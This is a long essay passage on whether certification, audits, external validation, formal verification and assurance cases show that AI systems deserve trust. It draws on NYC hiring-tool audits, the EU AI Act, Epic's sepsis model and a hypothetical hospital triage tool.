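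If employers publish mainly good results, the published audits will make hiring software look better than it is, even if each one is accurate. A job applicant who reads ten good audits doesn't know how many bad ones went unpublished.

Some of the good results may also be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race the employer hadn't recorded. Suppose another 40 applicants in the example with 100 men and 100 women didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool advanced 10 of them, it advanced 50 of 140 women, and the impact ratio is about 0.71 instead of 0.8.

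For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this comparison, since many members of a group can score above the median while almost none reach the top 5%. An independent auditor could therefore calculate everything correctly and still miss the bias that keeps applicants from getting interviews.

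The law did some good by producing the first public figures, which researchers could reanalyse. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers stop and measure what their tools do. But they can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, and an employer that drops its software may go back to recruiters who are more biased than the software was.

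### Checking the city's checks

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

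The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the quality of the audits or the independence of the auditors. These companies were also easier to check than companies that had published nothing.

The city had competent people available in its Office of Technology and Innovation, but the department did not consult them when deciding whether companies had violated the law. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook.

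These counts come from a law firm and a consultancy that sell advice to employers worried about enforcement, so both have some reason to make the findings sound serious. But their figures agree, and the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city denied that there was evidence of widespread violations and declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It can hardly know how widespread violations are if it mostly waits for complaints, because job applicants rarely know what software has rejected them.

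### Who checks AI systems in Europe

Under Article 43 of the AI Act as published in 2024, providers assess most of the systems on the high-risk list themselves, including software for hiring and credit scoring. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. A hiring tool that needs an independent auditor in New York can therefore be sold in the EU without one, although the EU imposes many more requirements on its provider.

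Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. Only the quality management standard is available so far, and these providers may need notified bodies if the other standards aren't ready in time.

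AI in products that EU law already regulates generally goes through the assessment procedure for that product, so a notified body would assess a surgical robot, as it does other risky medical devices. The triage tool is on the high-risk list, and the AI Act alone would let its supplier assess it. But the tool may also count as a medical device, and then the supplier may need a notified body.

The legislators gave a fair reason for limiting the use of outside assessors: existing certifiers were experienced in product safety, and AI poses different risks. The supplier of the triage tool knows the software better than any outsider and can inspect all of it, so self-assessment has the advantage in competence and access. An outside assessor who sees only the paperwork may be independent but learn very little, as TÜV did at PIP. The weakness of self-assessment is that an engineer who finds a serious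 fault the week before launch has to report it to people who want to launch.

Self-assessment also makes the standards more important, since a provider will often check its system against criteria that somebody else has written. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee, and the European Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The group then complained to the EU's ombudswoman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. In its answer to her, the Commission wrote that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Their review is a check on whether the standards fit the law, but outsiders still can't tell whether a provider's own employees helped to write the criteria it meets.

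### Outside auditors and independent certificates

In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may choose their auditors a month before the standards are set. The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors may see, whether they can publish it, and whether a company can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

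In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a proposal published in July by the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers "cannot earn trust through self-attestation" and that independent bodies should certify AI systems. Their economic argument comes from George Akerlof's work on used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer one. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it if a careless rival makes the same claims. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

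Publishing more information doesn't easily solve this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it. Employers in New York had the same reason to keep quiet when they decided whether to publish a bad audit.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits anyone. They worry that companies will do no more than meet minimum standards, because they gain nothing by doing better. They propose certificates with several levels. Companies could earn the lowest level with evidence many already collect, but higher levels would require stronger evidence of good results in real use. They hope buyers will come to demand the certificates, as large companies did with SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how suppliers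 protect customer data.

They acknowledge that certifiers might come to serve the companies they assess. Their safeguards include disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts. Such checks would have been useful in New York, where two sets of officials looked at the same companies and one found one problem while the other found 17. But certifiers who agree may all be missing the same fault, so someone should also compare their verdicts with what happens to the people affected.

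When a certificate wins contracts, companies also have more reason to cheat to get it. If the companies that want certificates pay the certifiers and can choose among them, the new certifiers will have the same reason to be lenient that TÜV had. A public body could instead assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund.

### O'Neill on accountability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that more checking can make professionals less trustworthy. British teachers, doctors and police officers faced more and more targets and audits, which were supposed to make them more accountable to the public. O'Neill thought the people in charge often chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure and control. Exam passes, for example, are not the only evidence of good teaching. Professionals who have to work to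 these indicators have less time and freedom to serve their pupils and patients.

O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but in a form she called intelligent accountability, in which institutions have some room to govern themselves and explain what they have done to people with the time and experience to judge it. In a 2013 talk, she said that the aim should be more trustworthiness rather than more trust, and that people need usable evidence of whether others are competent, honest and reliable. One of her examples was a shop that lets customers return what they don't like. The offer is easy to understand, and a shop that sells bad goods can't afford to make it.

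New York's audits fit her criticism well. The students often failed to find the reports within half an hour, although they had been trained to look for them. None of the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. An applicant could read every number and still not know whether a human recruiter would treat her better, because the law requires no figures about human recruiters. A supplier could offer evidence that anyone could understand by promising to pay for a second, human review of every rejected applicant who asked for one.

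O'Neill's argument is weaker if it is read as saying that society should rely on goodwill instead of sanctions. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine counts against that view, since doctors have professional ideals and also medical boards that can take away their licences. There is also experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution (*Truth-telling by third-party auditors*, 2013, cited by Wright and colleagues). Factories usually chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and told that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

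The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, without changing what they measured or making them better people. This is strong evidence that institutions matter, although pollution is much easier to remeasure than fairness. O'Neill could accept the result, because her complaint was about bad indicators and unusable evidence, and the Gujarat reforms led auditors to report more honestly without adding indicators.

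Sanctions work only for faults that somebody can detect and trace to the person responsible. Engineers who care about patients can prevent some of the other faults, but a hospital can't see how much its supplier's engineers care, and a new owner could replace them next year. The hospital therefore has good reason to want sanctions as well.

The Expert Group suggested certifying AI systems to help people who can't understand the systems themselves, but its guidelines say that certification can "never replace responsibility". It wanted certificates to come with ways for people to have decisions reviewed and obtain redress. If the triage tool ranks a patient too low and she dies in the waiting room, the supplier may point to its certificate, the assessor to the limits of its contract, and the hospital to the supplier and the assessor. The hospital can settle part of this before it buys the tool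 by asking the assessor what it examined and who decided what to examine, and by writing into the purchase contract that the supplier will pay for harm to patients even if the tool has passed every assessment.

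## How trustworthiness depends on the use and on who is trusting

A contract that makes the supplier pay for harm helps after something has gone wrong. Before switching on the triage tool, the hospital wants to know whether last spring's test on another hospital's records is much of a guide to how the tool will work for its own patients. The transfer premise is that a tool that met the criteria at the other hospital also meets them at this one.

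### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software many hospitals use for medical records, released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

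*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the AUC, which is how often the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

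The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 were sepsis cases, so about one alert in eight was right. Doctors had already noticed most of those 843 cases. Only 183 of the patients had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of this gap comes from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined and timed sepsis, rather than from a failure of transfer. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. But Epic had built its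 model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The specification premise therefore failed here too, because a nurse gains little from an alarm that goes off as the doctor is ordering antibiotics.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence about transfer. It includes a study of the same model in nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. In the two hospitals with the worst results, about 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 5% in the two with the best.

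Some tools transfer better. Epic's index for predicting which patients will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported, but the results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the hospital and the patients. A hospital that knows only the supplier's figure can't tell where in that range its own results will fall.

### The newer version

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It performed better than the first version in all four, and its AUC was broadly in line with the 0.83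 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old results are therefore mostly of historical interest, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
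| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 on the model's 0-to-100 scale, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Michigan's AUC also doesn't cover the 30% of its sepsis patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a blood count. The researchers had to leave them out because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without one.

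The share of a sepsis model's alerts that are right depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model catches cases and wrongly flags other patients at the same rates. A model might catch 60% of cases and wrongly flag 6% of other patients. In a hospital where 4% of patients have sepsis, it would flag 240 of every 10,000 patients correctly and 576 wrongly, so 29% of its alerts would be right. In a hospital where 1% have sepsis, it would flag 60 correctly and 594 wrongly, so only 9% would be right. If the criterion were that at least a quarter of alerts be right, the model would meet it in the first hospital but fail it in the second, where nurses might learn to ignore its alerts.

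The definition of sepsis still matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in Massachusetts and got an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They recorded the model's scores without showing them to staff, before the hospitals decided whether to use it. They found no decline in its performance over the five and a half months of the test.

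The triage hospital could also run a silent trial. This could give it good evidence that the tool works there, though it wouldn't make the general transfer premise true. The hospital would then be relying mainly on its own trial, and the certificate would have helped it narrow down which tools to try.

### When the software changes

A silent trial is evidence about the version the hospital tested. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Roughly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects what the system is for or whether it meets the requirements.

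Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, shows how hard this can be to apply. In one example, a certified triage system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out, mainly among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The provider insists it's the same system and points to its stable accuracy. Many of the doctors think it needs a full reassessment, which would be expensive. Eleven other institutions also have licences for the system.

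Ferrario's earlier test for whether a retrained system is still the same one suggests that the system that passed no longer exists, unless the provider had set out the changes in advance. The fairness constraints and new explanations change the system's trustworthiness criteria, and the retraining probably reflects a drop in its level of trustworthiness.

This test is too strict if taken literally, since an update that halved the number of missed emergencies would also change the level of trustworthiness. A regulator may want to know about such an update, but it would be odd to discourage it by requiring a full assessment. Ferrario offers the test as a way to clarify disputes, not as a finished procedure, and it is useful for that purpose. A provider who has committed in writing to what the system will do can't easily claim afterwards that nothing important has changed.

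A similar problem arises with two systems at the same time. Ferrario imagines a vendor that sells two versions of a face recognition system to two airports. One version is faster and costs much more, but both are equally accurate. Officials argue that the two are the same product when used to check queues of passengers. If the officials are right, evidence about one version may also count for the other. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for deciding whether two versions are the same, and mostly leaves the question to standards and the rules for particular sectors.

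These judgements matter for licences, insurance and liability, but whether the old evidence still applies matters more to the hospital than whether the system is the same. The nine networked hospitals had the same sepsis model, and it was nearly useless in some of them. When the triage hospital's new records software began leaving the pulse field empty, nobody had modified the tool. The rule on substantial modifications doesn't cover changes in the patients or in the hospital's other software, so someone has to monitor for them.

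### Who trusts the system, and to do what

A system that works equally well everywhere may still not deserve everyone's trust. Philosophers often describe trust as a relation between three things: the one who trusts, the person or thing trusted, and what they are trusted to do. A woman may trust her surgeon to remove her appendix without trusting him to look after her dog. Hawley's account has this form, since people commit to doing particular things. Paaßen and colleagues likewise ask when trusting an AI system to do a specific task is justified.

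If trustworthiness also depends on the system, the use and who is trusting, then "this system is trustworthy" is an incomplete statement. In the same way, "this ladder is long enough" is neither true nor false until we know who is climbing and what they want to reach. A certificate specifies the system, and a good one also specifies the task and the setting, but it seldom specifies the people who are supposed to trust the system.

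For some systems, it hardly matters what the system is used for or who is trusting it. Everyone who posts a letter wants the sorting machine to read the postcode correctly, so a machine that deserves one customer's trust will usually deserve another's. But the use and the person trusting matter a great deal for the certified health score in Paaßen and colleagues' example, which an insurer uses to raise people's premiums. A doctor could use the same score to decide whom to invite for a check-up.

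Suppose the score wrongly rates 50 out of 1,000 people as high-risk and misses 10 who will fall ill. At the clinic, 50 people have an unnecessary check-up and 10 lose the chance of early treatment. At an insurer that charges high-risk customers an extra €600 a year, the 50 overpay by a total of €30,000 a year, while the 10 avoid the surcharge. An assessor with the clinic in mind would want the developer to reduce the number of missed cases, even if the number of people wrongly rated high-risk rose from 50 to 100. That would be sensible for patients, but it would double the number of insurance customers who overpay.

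So the same scoring software, with the same certificate, could deserve a patient's trust to help find illnesses early but not a customer's trust to set a fair price. The insurer may still find it trustworthy for pricing, since the insurer loses nothing when a healthy customer pays too much, unless she leaves.

The customer has to decide whether to accept the whole arrangement, because the insurer decides what counts as high-risk, which updates to install and what happens to people with a bad score. She may distrust only the insurer, and her distrust might disappear if a public clinic took over the same software. Certifying the software wouldn't resolve her doubts about the arrangement.

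Paaßen and colleagues call a justified, careful stance of this kind "healthy distrust", and they don't treat it as a failure that better design should remove. They also think people can trust and distrust the same system at once, for example by trusting it with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrusting it with anything else. Even an accurate explanation may give someone a good reason to distrust a system. For example, a customer might distrust the score more, perhaps rightly, if the insurer explained that it depends heavily on her postcode.

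Distrust can also be misplaced. A customer who concludes from her premium that the score is worthless may ignore a doctor's invitation based on the same score and miss an early diagnosis. Under the three-place analysis, she can distrust the insurer's use of the score without rejecting the doctor's.

### Acceptable to whom?

In 2024 Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the EU's legislators had treated whether AI is trustworthy and whether its risks are acceptable as the same question in the AI Act. In their view, the legislators worked with too simple an idea of trust and overstated what the law could achieve.

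The first part of this charge fits the aim in the Act's recitals that high-risk systems pose no unacceptable risks. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management process. The triage supplier, for example, doesn't have to ask patients whether they find the remaining risks acceptable. Standards may guide the provider's judgement, and an authority may later disagree with it.

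An average can make a risk look more acceptable than it is to some of the people who bear it. Let 95% of emergency patients speak the local language well, and let the tool miss 1.8% of their emergencies. If it misses 5.8% among the other patients, the overall rate is:

*0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 5.8% = 2.0%*

A supplier who promised to miss no more than 2% has kept the promise, but a patient in the smaller group faces more than three times the risk that other patients do, and she may reasonably ask who accepted that higher risk for her.

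Legislators have some justification for setting a limit, since somebody has to and nobody can negotiate a miss rate with each emergency patient. Public bodies also decide how much risk is acceptable in medicines, bridges and drinking water, and people sensibly rely on all three. Such decisions are easier to defend when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, can challenge the limit, and know who set it. A hospital could meet some of these conditions by publishing its limits for each group of patients and letting patients' representatives question them.

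Accepting a risk is different from trusting. A man with chest pains will accept an AI triage tool if the only emergency department within fifty miles uses it. He may still think that the hospital bought it to save money and that it will probably rank his case as less urgent than it is. He accepts the risk because his alternatives are worse, so his acceptance is little evidence of whether the tool or the hospital deserves his trust.

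### Trust as a relationship built over time

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, make a more radical criticism. They think frameworks such as the EU's are wrong to treat trustworthiness as something a system can have by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and mutual care and the good of the community come before individual gain.

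On their view, people build trust over time in relationships that carry obligations of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. An audit can't create such a relationship. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a system that follows every rule, and developers shouldn't treat that distrust as an error to correct.

Amugongo and colleagues consider it infeasible to discard the existing checklists and tools, so they want developers to add four principles to them: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. Their approach centres on long-term collaboration with the communities that a system affects, from the first design onwards. Drawing on Cornelius Ewuoso, they add that explaining an opaque medical system is necessary but not enough, and that developers should also involve the community and record whom they consulted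 and how they used their input.

This could be useful in practice even to someone who rejects the philosophy. If the triage supplier had spent a year working with families who speak little of the local language, a family would probably have mentioned that nurses ask them fewer questions and write less down. The supplier might then have found the fault that no fairness criterion covered.

There is a serious objection to the philosophy itself. Amugongo and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a relation that people "do or experience", but people experience trust, which they can place in someone who doesn't deserve it. A swindler may spend years befriending his victims, and their trust in him is real. If trustworthiness were something people experience, he would be trustworthy until they discovered the theft. A company could likewise win a community's trust through patient, friendly meetings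 and then sell it a bad triage tool.

A defender of the relational view can reply that deserving trust may itself depend on a relation. A lawyer owes confidentiality to her client but not to the other side, so she can deserve her client's trust without deserving theirs, whatever any of them feels about her. Deserving trust can therefore depend on a relation without being a matter of opinion. Similarly, a dose of medicine may be safe for an adult but dangerous for a child, whatever the child's parents believe. Nyrup's account, which ties trustworthiness to the norms that should govern a social practice, is relational in this sense too.

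The reply works, but only if we give up the idea that trustworthiness is something people experience. The swindler was untrustworthy all along because he was always breaking the obligations of honesty that his friendships created. Amugongo and colleagues' own list of obligations is enough to establish this. Their view is strongest on what developers owe particular people because of their past dealings with them, and weakest on how those people feel.

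*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from psychology that separates perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness, which depends on how well a system's characteristics fit the individual user's standards. Actual trustworthiness can then vary from person to person without depending on whether each person trusts the system. Like the engineers' definition, though, the model needs to be restricted to standards that the user is entitled to hold. Otherwise, a system could count as trustworthy just because its users expect very little.

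### Do labels raise trust?

Experiments with certification labels show the difference between being trusted and deserving trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning or recommending music. They rated how much they would trust the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them an existing Swiss label for digital services, based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and asked them to rate the same AI again as if it had received the label.

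Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use the AI, and 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label. But the same people gave both ratings, and the label was the only new information they received in between, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. They also rated a description, and may act differently when a real system turns down their loan.

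Later results are less favourable to labels. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) are consistent with this. One person insisted that "there must be something centralized" so that companies can't all invent their own labels. People who reason like this are trusting the issuer instead of the system, and whether that is wise depends on the issuer's competence and incentives.

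Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group got an automated adviser with no further information, a second was told that a reliable agency had certified it, a third was told that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and a fourth got a certified human adviser. These assurances had almost no effect on trust, though the median investment was somewhat higher with the proof, at €65,000 compared with €50,000. The participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. That reaction is understandable, but the result of an investment is a poor guide to whether an adviser deserves trust, because good advisers sometimes lose money and reckless ones sometimes make a lot.

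Tausch and colleagues mention that labels may raise trust only up to a certain point, which could explain the mixed findings. This would fit the Swiss survey, where the label helped more with the high-stakes uses that people had trusted less to begin with. Differences in method between the studies could also explain the mixed findings.

Calling AI "trustworthy" may also affect what people expect of it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording made no significant difference to how people judged particular scenarios, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, as Baier thought, the label suggests that a car has goodwill, which it lacks.

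None of this is evidence that a labelled system deserves more trust. In the Swiss survey, both ratings were of the same AI, so the label raised trust by nine points without making the AI more trustworthy. Some of the people the researchers interviewed beforehand worried about "blind trust" because the label didn't include the AI's accuracy. Only two of the 12 interviewees thought that the label's "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the survey, just 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

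Raising trust in labelled systems is useful if they are trustworthy. Of the 1,000 invented systems in the earlier example, 820 passed their assessment, and 120 of those were untrustworthy. If a label persuaded nine more people in every hundred to rely on each system that passed, about 15% of the new reliance would be on untrustworthy systems. The label would do more good than harm if the benefit from the other 85% outweighed the harm from that 15%, but for medical tools the harm could easily be larger.

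A better experiment would give people some systems that work well and some that don't, label them as a real assessor would, including mistakes, and measure whether the labels help people choose the better systems. It should also include people in different roles, because a label that helps a hospital manager pick a good triage tool may do nothing for a patient, who can't choose the tool.

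## Proofs and assurance cases as stronger grounds for trust

A manager who sees a label on the triage tool learns that somebody examined it, but not why the findings should persuade her. The supplier could offer her a mathematical proof, which would guarantee that its software meets a specification but not that the tool is trustworthy. Or it could offer an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

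### How a program can come with a guarantee

In formal verification, an engineer describes in a formal language what a program must do and how the machine it runs on behaves. She then proves that the program can't violate this specification on such a machine. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

A proof checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an unreliable author. For this reason, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes writing proofs as one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

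A proof covers every input, not only those somebody tested. A program that reads ten bytes of data has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. A proof also can't be passed by a program that behaves well only when it is being tested. If the specification requires a car's emission controls to run whatever the position of the steering wheel, software like Volkswagen's could not meet it.

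The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code always follows an abstract description of how the kernel should behave. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

The seL4 team initially had to trust several things, including the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. The team has since removed the compiler from the list for some processors by checking the translated code as well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.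 They no longer apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 team regards this list as a strength, because a reviewer can study a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is mostly right, and few AI suppliers could produce such a list. But the team admits an exception for part of how the kernel uses memory. There, the checker can't confirm that the team found all the conditions the proof needs, so readers have to trust that it did.

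### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, which would be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) in a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs at a billion lines of code.

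The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the library.

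The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time and use a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of one type of processor. They also don't rule out other kinds of bug. A library for reading image files could meet the specification even if it showed every photograph upside down, and so could a program that quit immediately without opening the file.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app, including that the two people in a conversation are who they appear to be and that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People don't need to read the proof, because the checker has verified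 it, but they do have to judge whether the 26,000 lines describe the right properties and the real processor.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified programs still turn out to have bugs, mostly outside the verified part. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes used an AI agent to attack a file-compression program whose makers had proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for files up to a gigabyte. In more than 105 million attempts, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime, the underlying software that every program in the same language uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

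The specification can also be wrong. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, looks back on nine years of HACL*, a verified encryption library that Firefox and Linux use. Most of its bugs were in surrounding unverified code, but the team twice found mistakes in the specifications. Until then, the team had valid proofs that the code met a faulty description of what it should do.

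The specification premise applies here too, and it matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the hard part is no longer constructing proofs but choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the experience with HACL* supports their claim. Keles would like people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified software". The unqualified phrase could mislead buyers in the same way as "assessed against all seven requirements".

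### What the triage supplier could prove

After the model scores each patient, an ordinary program in the triage tool lists the patients in order. Suppose its specification requires only that no patient be listed before one with a higher score. A program that always produced an empty list would satisfy this. The supplier also has to require that every scored patient appear on the list exactly once. A proof that the program meets both requirements would then be well worth having, since a patient left off the list could die in the waiting room.

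The supplier could also prove that the tool shows a warning whenever the pulse field is empty. That would have prevented the trouble in November, when the hospital's new records software began leaving the field blank, but someone would have had to anticipate an empty field.

A proof about the software alone can't establish that it misses at most 2% of emergencies. Two women of the same age may have the same pulse, blood pressure and nurse's note when only one of them is having a heart attack. The tool receives identical data about both, so it can't rank both correctly except by luck. How often this happens depends on the patients and the nurses, and the hospital can find out only by observing them.

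Fairness is similar. The supplier could prove that the tool never uses a patient's language when it calculates the score. The proof would be correct, but the tool would still rank patients who speak little of the local language too low because their notes are shorter.

A proof makes the verification premise about as certain as it can be for anything the supplier can express in a formal language. It does not show whether the specification captures the purpose of the requirement, or whether the requirements cover everything that matters. For example, the supplier's fee for each admission is not in the code, so a proof about the code would not account for it.

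### An assurance case for the triage tool

Engineers who can't prove that a system is acceptable can still make a structured argument that it is, called an assurance case. The case starts with a top claim about a particular use of the system. Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. A defeater may be evidence that a claim is false, or it may only show that the evidence offered for the claim doesn't support it.

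For the triage tool, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for nurses in this hospital's emergency department to use the tool's ranking as advice on which adults to see first. Five sub-claims could support it. The evidence comes from the assessment behind the seven ticked boxes, including the assessors' test, in which the tool missed three of 200 past emergencies.

| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | Defeater | What would answer it |
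|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 2% of emergencies | It missed 3 of 200 | A tool that misses 3.8% would do at least this well about one time in 20 | A silent trial with 12 or fewer misses in 1,000 emergencies |
| It is about as safe for every group of patients | Similar miss rates by sex and age | Nobody compared patients by language | A comparison by language, and longer notes |
| Nurses correct its worst mistakes | The screen has an override button | Nobody knows whether busy nurses use it | A drill with some deliberately wrong rankings |
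| It gets the data it was built for | It did in the spring | New records software can leave the pulse blank | A warning for missing data, with a proof that it always appears |
| The supplier has no reason to inflate rankings | None | The supplier earns a fee for each admission | A flat fee |

The tool had passed the human oversight check because it has an override button. The button's presence on the screen is not evidence for the sub-claim about nurses, which is what the hospital needs to know. The fairness check has the same problem.

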